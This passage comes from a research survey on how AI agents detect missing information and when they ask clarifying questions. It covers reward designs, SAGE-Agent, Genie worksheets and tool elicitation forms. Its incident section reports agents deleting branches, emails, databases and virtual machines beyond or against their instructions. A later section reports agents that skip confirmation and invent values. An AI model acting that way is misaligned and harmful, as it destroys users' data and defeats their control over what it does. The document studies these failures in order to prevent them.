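Users can help by stating limits before they hand over a task. Huang and colleagues, who found that agents rarely ask about constraints, suggest saying which data the agent may open, which operations it may perform and which changes need approval.

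### Missing information or a broken instruction?

Missing information accounts for only some real incidents. Anthropic describes a clear case of it from its internal log, in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the remote server, which colleagues may share, and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern. The user may have meant only the local copies. The request left the object slot open, and the agent filled it with the wider reading.

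In other cases, the user had been explicit. Ji and colleagues cite a 2025 incident in which an agent from the software company Replit reportedly ran destructive commands during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the system. Qu and colleagues put the loss at more than 1,200 records. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked the agent OpenClaw to suggest emails to archive or delete and told it to do nothing until she approved. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that it started deleting emails anyway, apparently because it lost the instruction from its working memory while processing a large inbox. A clarifying question would not have helped, because she had already given the answer.

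The PocketOS deletion also mostly belongs in this group, since the agent reportedly had instructions against it. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, reports that the company had a 30-hour outage and recovered its data two days later.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a case in which a user authorized GPT-5.6 Sol to delete virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. The model couldn't find those names where it searched, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking. It killed running processes and removed working copies of code, and later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be lost. The user had filled the object slot correctly, but the model replaced the value when its lookup failed. A program that compared the machines in the command with those in the user's message could have caught the error without judging what the user meant.

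OpenAI reports that such behavior is rare, though more common in GPT-5.6 Sol than in its predecessor. The next model, GPT-6 Astra, seems better. It drew about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Those flags cover many kinds of misbehavior, so they don't measure how often Astra guesses at a target.

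Some deletions result from a faulty command rather than a misread request or an ignored rule. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 erased a handful of users' home directories when it made a mistake while trying to redirect a variable that normally points to the home directory. No question to the user would have revealed the error.

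## Training and prompting models to notice gaps without a schema

A check on the operation, the object and the environment still needs a developer to list the dangerous actions and keep that list up to date. The rival view is that agents need better judgment rather than more slots, because a capable language model can read any request, work out what is missing and ask for it without such a list.

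### The case for relying on the model

A developer who writes a slot schema also uses judgment, imagining the task and noting what could go wrong. A language model has learned from many texts about backups, including accounts of lost data, and can apply that knowledge to the machine it is working on. If it opens the folder and finds files that depend on one another, it can ask a question that no developer planned. It can do the same for a shared drive or a customer list.

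Models also seem to notice more gaps than they ask about. In Wang and colleagues' tests, o3-mini asked about most gaps only when told to check. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) similarly describes models that recognize an ambiguous query when prompted to look for ambiguity but otherwise often answer it directly. If models already have the ability, the remaining problem is getting them to use it.

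*ClarEval* (2026) gives an example of a model noticing a missing detail without having been given a slot for it. When asked to "organize" some items, GPT-5 Coder asked whether this meant sorting them and, if so, in which order. Qwen2.5-Coder first asked about the structure of the items and took three turns to reach the sort order. CodeLlama-70B, a much weaker model, sorted the items by ID without asking.

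Finding such gaps can greatly improve performance. According to Daniel Vaughan's *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), the baseline success rate on *ClarEval*'s programming problems was 9% with ambiguous instructions and 89% with clarified ones. Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, asked about three-quarters of the necessary questions.

### Asking the model to rate the request

An agent shopping for a shirt can be unsure for two reasons. The shop may have many similar shirts, or the user may not have mentioned a color. Only the second is a reason to ask the user, but a single confidence score mixes the two. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, therefore had the model write two scores at every step. *Action confidence* rates the agent's next action. *Request uncertainty* rates the user's request on this scale:

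- **0:** the request has exactly one correct interpretation.
- **0.5:** it leaves open at least one choice on which the user probably has an unstated preference.
- **1:** critical details are missing, and many interpretations are equally valid.

The model writes this score and a reason for it before it chooses an action. If the score is 0.5 or higher, it must ask for clarification. The method needs only a prompt, so it works with commercial models whose internal probabilities developers can't see.

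Matsnev tested it in a simulated online shop and a simulated household, with 100 tasks for each combination of model, method and environment. Half the tasks were underspecified. In the shop, these requests lacked details such as color and material, and in the household they lacked either the object or its destination, as in "put a mug somewhere".

The table shows how many of the underspecified tasks each model caught. It also gives the F1 score, which combines that share (*recall*) with the share of the tasks it asked about that really were underspecified (*precision*):

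F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Model | Shop: gaps caught | Shop: F1 | Household: gaps caught | Household: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 10.5% | 0.15 | 48.4% | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.0% | 0.61 | 92.9% | 0.72 |
| GLM-4.7 | 82.9% | 0.76 | 60.9% | 0.67 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 51.1% | 0.51 | 74.2% | 0.64 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 25.5% | 0.25 | 72.9% | 0.72 |
| Asking on every task (calculated) | 100% | 0.67 | 100% | 0.67 |

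Prompting for two separate scores instead of a single confidence score raised the average F1 from 0.18 to 0.46 in the shop and from 0.39 to 0.68 in the household. But an agent that asked on every task would catch every gap and be right half the time, which gives an F1 of 0.67. Only GLM-4.7 clearly beat that in the shop. F1 favors an agent that always asks, because it doesn't count the times an agent correctly stays silent. But GPT-5.1 also did poorly when those were counted, choosing correctly between asking and proceeding in only 44% of the shopping tasks. The published figures imply that it asked on about a quarter of the complete requests and a tenth of the incomplete ones.

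The extra instructions may also distract the model. Average success across all the models and five sets of tasks fell only slightly, from 28.6% with one score to 27.0% with two, but GPT-5.1's success on tasks in simulated copies of real websites fell from 32.1% to 19.2%. In runs that failed only with the second score, Matsnev found that agents reasoned at length about whether the request was complete, then gave little thought to the action.

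The action confidence scores were also too high for every model tested, so a developer can't use them as probabilities in the expected-loss rule.

### Giving the job to a separate agent

If looking for gaps distracts an agent from its work, a second agent can look for them instead. Edwards and Schuster (2026) tested this on software repair in *Ask or Assume?*, using a version of the SWE-bench Verified benchmark with details removed from the problem descriptions. A main agent explores and edits the code, while an intent agent reads the record of that work and looks for missing information.

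The table shows how many tasks Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved in the OpenHands harness.

| Setup | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Details missing, no questions allowed | 54.8% |
| One agent, told to check for gaps at every turn | 61.2% |
| A separate agent checks for gaps | 69.4% |
| One agent, told that details are missing and made to ask | 70.4% |
| Full description | 70.8% |

The figure for the full description comes from a comment posted with *Ask or Assume?*. Vaughan gives it as 70.4%, but the research-summary site ScienceToStartup (2026) attributes that number to the agent that had to ask. Either way, the separate agent recovered nearly all of the loss.

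The pair also chose fairly well when to ask. Vaughan reports that it asked on 68.8% of tasks. It solved 76.9% of the others, and the agent that couldn't ask solved 77.6% of those tasks. Where the pair did ask, it solved 66.0%, while the totals imply that the agent without questions solved only about 44%. So nearly all the gain came from tasks on which the pair asked.

Splitting the work between two agents also moved the questions earlier. When a single agent did both jobs, 44% of its questions came late in the run, after it had probably committed to an approach. With two agents, 85% came in the early and middle stages. For an agent that might delete something, the timing of questions could matter more than the number.

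But every task in this experiment had details missing, so it didn't measure how often the intent agent would interrupt a user whose request was complete. The agent that had to ask did at least as well without any detector. The newer Kimi K2.6 also solved 69.4% of tasks with a separate intent agent, but it asked questions on 87% of them and averaged 8.7 questions when it did, compared with 3.1 for Claude.

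### Rewarding questions for what the answers reveal

A model can learn which questions to ask if training rewards the useful ones. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to ask questions on an agent's behalf. The model's reward is larger when the user's answer makes their true goal easier to predict.

Let *x* be the conversation so far, *Q* the question, *A* the user's answer, and *g*₁ to *g*ₗ the *L* pieces of text that state the true goal. The reward is

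*R* = (1/*L*) Σⱼ log P(*g*ⱼ | *x*, *Q*, *A*, earlier pieces) − (1/*L*) Σⱼ log P(*g*ⱼ | *x*, earlier pieces)

Suppose the true goal is "delete backups over 90 days", which for simplicity has four pieces: "delete", "backups", "over" and "90 days". Before any question, the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. It asks how old a backup must be, and the user answers "more than 90 days". The last probability rises to 0.8 and the others stay the same, so

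*R* = ¼ × ln(0.8 / 0.1) ≈ 0.52

If the model had asked "Can you tell me more?" and the user had just repeated the request, the probabilities would hardly have changed and the reward would have been about 0. Not asking earns exactly 0. If an irrelevant answer had halved the last probability, the reward would have been about −0.17.

The simulated user has to be strict for this to work. If it revealed the whole goal in reply to any question, the model would learn to ask vague questions. Deng and colleagues' simulator reveals information during training only when a question is specific and relevant.

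They trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model on 500 simulated customer-service conversations for a shop, then tested it with five different agents on 115 new shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. Average success rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, with 1.2 questions per task. An untrained model with 8 billion parameters asked more than twice as many questions and lowered the average slightly, to 23.0%.

The gain of 3.7 points may be small because missing information didn't cause many of the failures. Deng and colleagues' weakest Qwen agent succeeded 15.4% of the time without questions, 17.8% with the trained model and only 18.0% when it received the user's full intent at the start. When Deng and colleagues raised the limit on questions, success rose at first, then leveled off or fell.

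Two features of this design limit its use against unsafe gap-filling. The reward weights every piece of the goal equally, so learning the name of a log file can raise the reward as much as learning which server to wipe. The questioning model also runs only after the agent has made a tool call and received the result, which is acceptable when a search fails but too late to prevent a mistaken deletion.

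### Teaching a model when to ask

The information gain reward mainly teaches a model what to ask. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) adds a second reward, for asking at the right time. Its method, CIGAsk, trains a model to answer questions about tables and passages of text.

For each question the model asks, CIGAsk compares the log probability of the correct final answer with and without the user's reply. A frozen copy of the model does the scoring, so that the standard doesn't shift as training changes the model. CIGAsk then adds a bonus or penalty that depends on whether people had labeled the original query as ambiguous:

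| | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous query | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear query | −0.3 | 0 |

In one example, a user asked for a company's "operating loss carryforward amount", but the table listed figures for both 2018 and 2019. A model that was only prompted asked for "more context", and when the user repeated the request, it gave a wrong total. The trained model asked which period the user meant and then gave the right figure.

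Li and colleagues tested a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on 1,952 queries about financial tables. All four versions of the model were trained with a reward for the accuracy of the final answer, and the researchers repeated the training leaving out one of the other rewards each time.

| Extra rewards | Asked on ambiguous queries | Asked on clear queries | Answer score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
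| Both | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.80 |
| Information gain only | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.74 |
| Ambiguity bonus only | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.74 |
| Neither | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.68 |

Training did more than prompting. With a prompt that let it choose whether to ask, the same base model asked a clarifying question on 32.9% of ambiguous queries and 41.0% of clear ones, so its choice of when to ask was worse than random. But almost all of the improvement in when to ask came from the bonus, which depends on human labels.

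The 26% rate on clear queries matters because only 16% of queries in this dataset are ambiguous. If the test queries have the same mix, the trained model would ask about 140 questions on ambiguous queries and 218 on clear ones for every 1,000 queries, so three in five questions would be unnecessary. The model asked less often in two general-knowledge tests, on 5.6% and 9.4% of queries.

### Empty fields and values with several readings

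A required slot can be empty, or it can contain a value with several possible meanings. A program can detect an empty destination slot. But a traveler who asks to fly to "the Bay Area" has filled the slot and could still mean San Francisco, Oakland or San Jose. A program would need a list of airports for each region to detect this ambiguity, whereas a language model may be able to detect it without one.

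Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *SpeakRL*, trained a model to ask a question when it has partial information but several values remain plausible. They used conversations from MultiWOZ to generate about 25,000 new ones containing this situation. The model first reasons privately about whether anything is unclear and then writes a question. It gets one reward for using the required format and another for the quality of the question, but none for completing the task. A second language model judges the question's quality on points such as relevance and specificity.

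Task success still rose. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model completed 25.6% of MultiWOZ tasks with a prompt alone and 46.2% after this training, slightly more than the 44.1% completed by the much larger Claude Sonnet 4. Conversations also shortened from 8.1 turns to 5.8. A simpler training method, which showed the model pairs of good and bad conversations, reached 45.7%, so the examples may matter more than the exact reward.

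These results support the rival view, but they come from a domain with a schema. MultiWOZ has a fixed set of slots, and Acikgoz and colleagues used its training conversations for both training and evaluation. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to resolve ambiguous values in familiar slots, which a check for empty slots can't do. It doesn't show that the model would find an unlisted slot in a new kind of task. The reward also has no penalty for unnecessary questions, which Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge could encourage a model to ask too many.

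### What developers tell their models

AI companies also give their models written guidance on when to ask for clarification. In its first Model Spec (2024), a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI told them to ask when a request was markedly unclear but to attempt one that was only mildly ambiguous. OpenAI has since revised the document several times, including in October 2026.

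Anthropic's constitution for Claude (2026) notes that waiting for a person during a long task can waste a lot of time, and suggests that Claude keep working in the meantime and make its choices easy to reverse. It also calls for special caution before destructive actions, since that is when a pause for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay.

This guidance states the expected-loss rule in words. It covers tasks that no developer foresaw, but the model must estimate both the chance of a mistake and the harm. If the model fails to detect that it is guessing, nothing prompts it to apply the guidance.

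### Who decides that something is missing?

Even if a model learns to ask questions without a schema, someone must still decide what counts as a gap when training or testing it. In Matsnev's shop, a request counts as underspecified if a detail was removed from it for the experiment. But a person who asks for a shirt under $30 may be happy with any color, and an unaltered request may still leave other choices open. Some of the models' apparent mistakes may therefore be reasonable decisions.

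CIGAsk relies on human labels in the same way. Li and colleagues warn that a model trained on these labels inherits the annotators' idea of ambiguity and may treat users unevenly depending on how they phrase requests.

The information gain reward doesn't need ambiguity labels, but it needs the true goal, so it misses prohibitions that the goal leaves out. Suppose a company must keep its backups for seven years, but the goal in the training data is "delete backups over 90 days". A question about legal rules would get almost no reward, because the answer wouldn't make that text easier to predict. Training could discourage the question if the answer made the text harder to predict. As with a slot schema, someone still has to foresee what matters, but users can't read those judgments because they are in the training data.

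Asking for clarification may be less useful in practice than tests with simulated users suggest. In Matsnev's tests, even a poor clarifying question about an underspecified task revealed the complete goal. CIGAsk's simulated user was GPT-4o, which was given the user's intended meaning. A real employee who asks an agent to clean up backups may not know the retention rules, may misunderstand the question or may have gone home. A model trained with simulated users who always have the answer gets no practice in deciding what to do without one.

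### Testing a question outside the model

All of these methods depend at some point on a model's own view of what is missing. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRA*, added a check that a program can carry out. It applies to requests for code, and works like this:

1. A model proposes many possible questions about the request, with two plausible answers to each.
2. It discards questions that are irrelevant or that the request already answers.
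3. For each remaining question, it writes three programs that assume the first answer and three that assume the second.
4. The system runs all six programs on at least seven shared inputs. It keeps the question only if, on some input, at least two programs in each group agree with each other and the two groups give different results.

The model then chooses from the remaining questions, one at a time, until it has no more to ask or has asked five. The check uses the same idea as Komatani and colleagues' significance score, which compared the search results for different readings of a sentence.

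Fang and colleagues compared CONTRA with other methods on 419 underspecified programming tasks, each with a list of questions worth asking, and 80 fully specified tasks. The table averages the results for GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Method | Share of needed questions that it asked | Share of its questions that were needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 19.3% | 41.6% |
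| Separate intent agent, from *Ask or Assume?* | 23.6% | 33.0% |
| Write several programs and ask if they disagree | 28.3% | 16.6% |
| CONTRA | 38.0% | 45.4% |

The separate intent agent did much worse here than its results on software repair suggested. It asked only slightly more of the needed questions than an ordinary prompt did, and more of its questions were unnecessary. The tasks differ, since a software repository has many clues about what a fix should do, while a short programming problem may not specify how to handle an unusual input. Still, a detector that works well on one kind of task may not work on another.

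Asking whenever several programs disagree produced the most unnecessary questions, because programs can also disagree when one has a bug. CONTRA reduces unnecessary questions by requiring agreement within each group. For GPT-5-mini, removing this requirement lowered the share of questions that were needed from 36.2% to 28.0%, but also allowed a few more good questions.

Fang and colleagues also tested two coding harnesses with the open model Qwen3.8 27B. Claude Code asked only 6.3% of the needed questions, and OpenHands asked 8.4%. Claude Code asked a question on 5% of the complete tasks, and OpenHands did so on 32.5%. With the same model, CONTRA asked 20.7% of the needed questions and asked a question on 5% of the complete tasks.

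Better questions improved the final programs only slightly. GPT-5.5 passed the tests on 62.5% of the underspecified tasks with an ordinary prompt and 64.6% with CONTRA. It may have guessed many of the missing details correctly, or failed to use the answers. None of these experiments measured whether better questions prevent harmful actions.

An agent also can't be relied on to list its own guesses afterward. In 40 coding tasks, Fang and colleagues had a model review Claude Code's changes without seeing the agent's report. Of the 262 decisions they collected, 116 appeared only in the independent review and 89 only in the list drawn from the agent's report, so the reviewer missed many too.

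Like the significance score, CONTRA's check can compare only the readings it is given, so it won't reveal a rule about keeping backups if none of those readings includes it.

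## Combining a schema with a language model

Hybrid designs use a language model to interpret the request and a schema to provide a reliable but narrow check. They vary widely in how much they leave to the model.

### How SAGE-Agent chooses a question

*Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) introduces SAGE-Agent, which uses the tool schemas that an agent already has. For example, a user might ask a phone assistant to call "Alex from work" when the contact list has two people called Alex but only one has a work number. An agent that considers only the wording asks which Alex the user means. When another user asks it to text Maya, who has two numbers, the agent picks the default without asking. In both cases, counting the values that fit the request would show whether a question is necessary.

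The agent works in a loop:

1. The model drafts one or more tool calls and marks any parameter it can't fill as unknown.
2. A program computes the certainty of each draft. If the highest certainty reaches a threshold, the agent runs that call.
3. Otherwise, the model writes several possible questions and labels each with the parameters it would settle.
4. The program scores the questions, and the agent asks the best one.
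5. The answer narrows the allowed values, and the program computes the certainties again.

The certainty of a call is the product of the certainties of its parameters:

- 1 if the model has written a value
- 1/*n* if the parameter is unknown and has *n* allowed values
- 0.0001 if it is unknown and could be anything, such as free text

The number of allowed values can depend on live data. If a folder contains only one file, an unspecified file name has a certainty of 1 and the agent doesn't ask for it. If the folder contains five files, the certainty is 1/5. The same missing detail can therefore matter on one machine and not on another, and the developer doesn't have to predict where it will matter.

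To score a question, the program sorts the possible calls into groups, so that all the calls in a group correspond to the same answer. Then

value = (sum of the highest certainty in each group) − (highest certainty overall)

score = value − λ × (number of times the agent has already asked about the parameters in this question)

The agent stops asking when the best score falls below α times the highest certainty, or when it reaches its question limit. It then runs the most certain call. Suri and colleagues set λ to 0.5 and α to 0.1.

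The paper presents the method as a POMDP, with a reward of 1 for running the call the user wanted, minus a penalty for asking questions. The value of a question is then the ordinary value of information, with every wrong call counted as the same loss of 1.

### A booking with two unknown values

Suppose a user types "Book me a flight to San Francisco on Tuesday" to a small airline that flies there from four cities and sells three classes of ticket. The model drafts this call, with question marks for the unknown values:

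`book_flight(origin=?, destination="SFO", date="2026-12-08", class=?)`

The draft could become any of 4 × 3 = 12 complete calls, each with a certainty of 1/4 × 1 × 1 × 1/3 = 1/12, or about 0.08. That is far too low to act on, so the program scores some questions:

| Question | Groups | Value | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where are you flying from? | 4 | 4/12 − 1/12 = 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
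| Which class would you like? | 3 | 3/12 − 1/12 = 0.17 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Where are you flying from, and in which class? | 12 | 12/12 − 1/12 = 0.92 | 0 | 0.92 |

The agent asks the combined question, and the user answers only "From Boston." Three calls remain, each with a certainty of 1/3. Asking about the class again has a value of 1 − 1/3 = 0.67 and a penalty of 0.5, so it scores 0.17. This is above the stopping limit of 0.1 × 1/3 = 0.03, so the agent asks again.

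If the user says "economy", the certainty rises to 1 and the agent books the flight. If the answer doesn't narrow the choice, a third question about the class would score 0.67 − 1.0 = −0.33, so the agent stops asking and books one of the three classes, although the formula gives no reason to prefer any of them.

The penalty applies only to repeated questions about the same parameter. At this setting, the system can never ask a third question about a parameter, because the penalty has reached 1 by then and the value of a question is always below 1. A limit of two questions is sensible for a ticket class, but it would also apply to the name of a database to delete.

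### What came from the schema and what came from the scoring

To test the agent, Suri and colleagues built ClarifyBench, a set of tasks that involve documents, vehicle controls, stock trading, travel and files. It includes 213 ambiguous requests. For the document tasks, they took successful tool calls, hid up to three of their arguments and had GPT-4o write requests that left those details out. A person then chose the best of five versions. During the test, a language model plays the user and answers only what the agent asks.

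The main measure is *coverage*, the share of tool calls with the right tool and parameter values. The table gives the results for GPT-4o on ambiguous requests.

| Method | Coverage | Right tool | Right parameter values | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent that can ask questions | 42.9% | 70.4% | 62.6% | 2.68 |
| Agent that compares possible solutions | 45.6% | 77.1% | 60.8% | 3.42 |
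| Prompt to look for ambiguities first | 54.3% | 75.6% | 66.8% | 2.07 |
| Schema details in the prompt | 55.7% | 79.8% | 68.0% | 2.56 |
| SAGE-Agent | 59.7% | 86.0% | 71.8% | 1.39 |

SAGE-Agent's coverage was 16.9 points higher than the plain agent's. An agent with just the schema details in its prompt gained 12.8 points, about three-quarters as much. The proportion was the same with Qwen2.5 14B, a smaller open model. Much of the benefit therefore came from giving the model better information about the tools, which doesn't require a formula.

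The scoring mainly reduced the number of questions, by 46% compared with the schema prompt, a drop that chance couldn't plausibly explain. The four-point gain in coverage is less certain. Scores varied widely from task to task, and if the published spreads are standard deviations, chance could explain a gap of this size.

SAGE-Agent still asked 1.08 questions per task when the initial request was complete, compared with 1.39 when it was ambiguous. Some of these questions may have concerned the follow-up requests that most tasks include, but even so, the agent didn't change its behavior much when information was missing.

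### Using certainty as a training reward

Suri and colleagues also used certainty to train models on about 9,000 examples from When2Call, the benchmark where models choose whether to call a tool, ask a question, answer directly or decline. The standard reward gave up to 2 points for choosing the right kind of response, plus fewer points for the correct format and the correct call. The certainty-weighted reward multiplied those 2 points by the certainty of the call, or by 1 minus that certainty if the model asked a question.

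Suppose the right response is to ask where the user is flying from, and four cities are possible. The certainty of the call is 1/4, so the question earns 2 × 3/4 = 1.5 points. With two possible cities, it would earn 1 point. The reward for asking is therefore greatest when many values remain possible.

The table shows how often models with 3 and 7 billion parameters chose correctly under three ways of reading their choice.

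| Model and test | Before training | Standard reward | Certainty-weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, model writes its own response | 36.5% | 55.0% | 65.2% |
| 3B, model picks from a list | 39.5% | 40.0% | 44.7% |
| 3B, most probable response | 34.5% | 38.4% | 35.9% |
| 7B, model writes its own response | 36.7% | 45.1% | 62.9% |
| 7B, model picks from a list | 39.7% | 44.9% | 46.2% |
| 7B, most probable response | 35.3% | 38.2% | 36.2% |

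The gains were large only when models wrote their own responses. This is the most realistic test, since an agent has no list to pick from, but it is also the closest to the training format. When the researchers compared the probabilities of the possible responses, as Ross and colleagues had for open models, the certainty-weighted reward did slightly worse than the standard one. Suri and colleagues also report the best of three training runs, which makes the results look a little better than they are.

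### An invented value counts as certain

SAGE-Agent's check for missing values depends on the accuracy of the model's first draft. If the model marks a flight's origin as unknown, the program can calculate whether to ask. But if the user gave no origin and the model fills in JFK, the origin gets a certainty of 1, just as if the user had asked to fly from New York. If the other values are present too, the agent books the flight without asking.

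The formula doesn't remove this error, which made ordinary tool schemas unreliable. The training instructions even allow it. They tell the model to mark values it can't determine or reasonably estimate, but add that "you can assume defaults where needed". The labels offer some protection in training, where a model that calls the tool when it should have asked loses the points for choosing correctly, but the agent has no labels at run time.

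The formula also can't represent a good guess. Suppose the user lives in Boston and usually flies from there, so the probability that Boston is the origin might be 90%. The expected-loss rule needs that probability, but the formula treats all four cities as equally likely if the model leaves the origin unknown, and treats Boston as certain if the model writes "Boston".

The other large gap is that certainty depends on the number of allowed values, not on the harm a wrong value could do. ClarifyBench has one tool that displays a file and another that deletes one. If the folder has five files and the request doesn't name one, a call to either tool has a certainty of 1/5. Once the model fills in a file name, either call has a certainty of 1.

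In the document tools, the more uncertain parameter can be the one where a mistake matters less. Several of these tools have a yes-or-no parameter for whether to overwrite the original file. If its value is unknown, its certainty is 1/2. The name of a duplicate file could be anything, so its certainty is 0.0001. Under the formula, the name is far more uncertain, although a bad name is easy to change and an overwritten file may be lost permanently.

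SAGE-Agent can also recover from a failed tool call by trying to correct it or asking the user about the error. This doesn't help with mistakes that produce no error, such as deleting the wrong file.

The procedure can fail to detect that "Clean up the old backups" is underspecified. If the model fills in 30 days as the age limit or puts the whole job into a single command, the program finds no unknown values, so it never checks whether to ask a question.

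A developer could account for harm by giving each tool its own loss for a mistake, so that deleting data requires more certainty than displaying it. This small change to the formula wouldn't catch invented values, because their certainty is already 1. To catch them, the system needs to record each value's provenance, meaning where it came from.

Dokme and Heck's controller applies a strict version of this check by taking new values only from the user's messages, but this can leave values wrong or missing. In one group of 198 omitted values, the rule restored the right value in 26 cases, inserted a different one in 60, and found no usable value in the other 112. An agent could ask the user in those 112 cases, but a value found in the user's messages can still be wrong, as it was in the 60.

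### Letting a form run the conversation

*Controllable and Reliable Knowledge-Intensive Task-Oriented Conversational Agents with Declarative Genie Worksheets* (Joshi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes Genie, a Stanford system that gives the language model a much smaller role. A developer writes a *worksheet*, a form that lists the fields for a task, their types and the conditions under which each one applies. The language model only translates the user's latest message into changes to the form and puts the system's next step into words.

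An ordinary program determines that next step. It answers any question the user has asked, confirms new values that need confirmation and asks for the first empty field. Once the form is complete, it carries out the task. This is close to the VoiceXML loop, with a language model in place of the fixed grammar.

Genie can also fill a field by searching. A user who wants "a romantic restaurant in NYC on Valentine's day" hasn't named a restaurant, so the system looks up candidates and uses the result in the booking. Unlike fields in simple frames, Genie's can hold a search as well as a value.

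Joshi and colleagues compared Genie with an ordinary tool-calling agent in a study with 62 people. Both systems used GPT-4 Turbo and could search the same data.

| Task | Goals completed, tool-calling agent | Goals completed, Genie |
|---|---|---|
| Reserving a restaurant | 54.5% | 91.6% |
| Submitting a support ticket | 0% | 80.0% |
| Enrolling in courses | 10.0% | 80.0% |
| All three | 21.8% | 82.8% |

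The tool-calling agent submitted forms too early in all three tasks, ignored instructions to confirm before acting, and invented information in roughly half of its conversations. Genie's program makes early submission much harder because it doesn't run a task's final action until the required fields have values. It also asks the user to confirm before it takes any action with side effects, which gives them a chance to notice an invented value.

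The study had only about ten conversations for each system and task, and today's better models probably follow instructions to confirm much more often than GPT-4 Turbo did. But a separate test suggests that the structure mattered more than the choice of model. On three sets of recorded conversations, Genie with the small GPT-4o-mini chose the next step better than GPT-4 Turbo did alone. In the set about trips, Genie scored 80.5 and GPT-4 Turbo scored 42.7.

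Errors still occur when the model misreads the user, which happened in 6% to 14% of cases, depending on the task. The worksheet can also be too rigid. About a fifth of the errors in the ticket task occurred because the user refused to give a required detail and the system couldn't continue without it. Most importantly, a developer has to write the worksheet first. Genie handles unexpected questions about a known task well, but it has no worksheet for a task that nobody foresaw.

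### Letting the tool ask the user

A tool's developer often knows more about its dangers than the agent does. The Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026), part of the common standard for connecting models to tools, lets a tool's server ask the user for information. The server is the program that carries out the tool's work. When it needs a value, it sends a short message and a schema for the answer. For a tool that deletes backups, the request might contain this:

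```
{
  "message": "Which backups on db-1 should be deleted?",
  "requestedSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "older_than_days": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1},
      "copies_to_keep":  {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1}
    },
    "required": ["older_than_days", "copies_to_keep"]
  }
}
```

The user's application can turn the schema into a form and check the answers before sending them. The schema must be a list of text, numbers, yes-or-no values and choices, with no nested structures. The Model Context Protocol's *Multi-round-trip requests* explains that a server used to contact the user's application while still handling the tool call. Since July 2026, the server has replied to the call with its request for input, and the application has sent the call again with the answers.

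The user can accept, decline or cancel. Declining is an explicit refusal, whereas cancelling may mean that the user closed the window. The standard has no separate response for "I don't mind", so a developer who wants to record indifference has to include it as one of the choices.

This arrangement could prevent some invented values, depending on how the developer designs the tool. If the tool's schema includes the age limit, the model can still fill in 30, and a server that requests only missing values won't check it with the user. If the developer leaves the age limit out of the tool's schema and collects it through the form, the model can't fill in a guess. The user then gets the question every time, whether or not the model detects that the limit is missing.

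These forms have weaknesses similar to those of confirmation. A form can include default values, and the standard recommends that applications pre-fill them. A user who clicks "accept" without reading has approved the developer's guess, so a field that controls deletion probably shouldn't have a default. Applications also don't have to support these forms, so the server has to handle those that can't show them.

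The form also covers only tools whose developers anticipated the danger. A proposal for the Agent Client Protocol, which connects agents to the applications people use them in, would let the agent itself send the same kind of form. That would work for any task, but the model would again have to notice the missing information first. Neither standard comes with measurements of how often the forms prevent mistakes.

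### Comparing a filled slot with the facts

A slot can be filled with a value that conflicts with the user's situation. *State-Grounded Conditioning* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a check for this in a Tencent system that coaches players during a computer game. A player might ask for a strategy that needs a creature they don't own, and a language model may recommend that strategy anyway.

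In their design, a separate model call extracts what the player's request requires, and a program compares those requirements with the player's actual inventory. It gives each mismatch one of three grades:

- *Hard* mismatches block a reply that assumes the requirement is met. A missing creature is one example.
- *Soft* mismatches concern secondary details.
- *Hints* concern preferences, such as style.

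The grades mark some problems as more serious than others, which SAGE-Agent's formula has no way to do. An agent cleaning up backups could use them too. Deleting the only complete backup would be a hard mismatch that stops the command, while an unusual file name might only need a mention.

Liu and colleagues tested the system on 200 sessions with about 1,000 replies, which people graded. Adding this check raised the share of sessions in which no reply misjudged the player's situation, from 46.5% to 56.5%. The share of replies that passed rose by only 0.8 percentage points, so the check may have prevented errors mainly in sessions that had no other errors. Another component, which tracks earlier advice, raised the session figure to 83.5%.

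The results don't isolate the check's effect, because the researchers added the components one after another and never removed one from the full system. They also didn't measure whether players did better. A coach only gives advice, so the worst a bad reply can do is lose the player a match. The check also depends on facts the program can look up. It can detect that a player lacks a creature, but not that a retention rule exists only in a company's contracts.

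### Inferring an empty slot instead of asking

Some hybrids use the schema to find an empty slot and have the model fill it. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Reasoning and Action*, give the example of a person who is traveling alone to Cambridge on Wednesday and later mentions a hotel. An ordinary slot-filling system asks for the date and number of guests, but theirs infers Wednesday and one guest from the conversation.

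The model infers values for the blank slots and reports its confidence in them. A second copy of the model, acting as a judge, questions the inferences for up to five rounds and accepts or rejects each one. The system matches accepted values to entries in its database and adds them to the dialogue state. A separately trained policy chooses what to do next.

Zhao and colleagues compared several ways to check the inferences on MultiWOZ, with a simulated user.

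| Treatment of empty slots | Tasks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No inference | 38.2% |
| Inference without a check | 49.0% |
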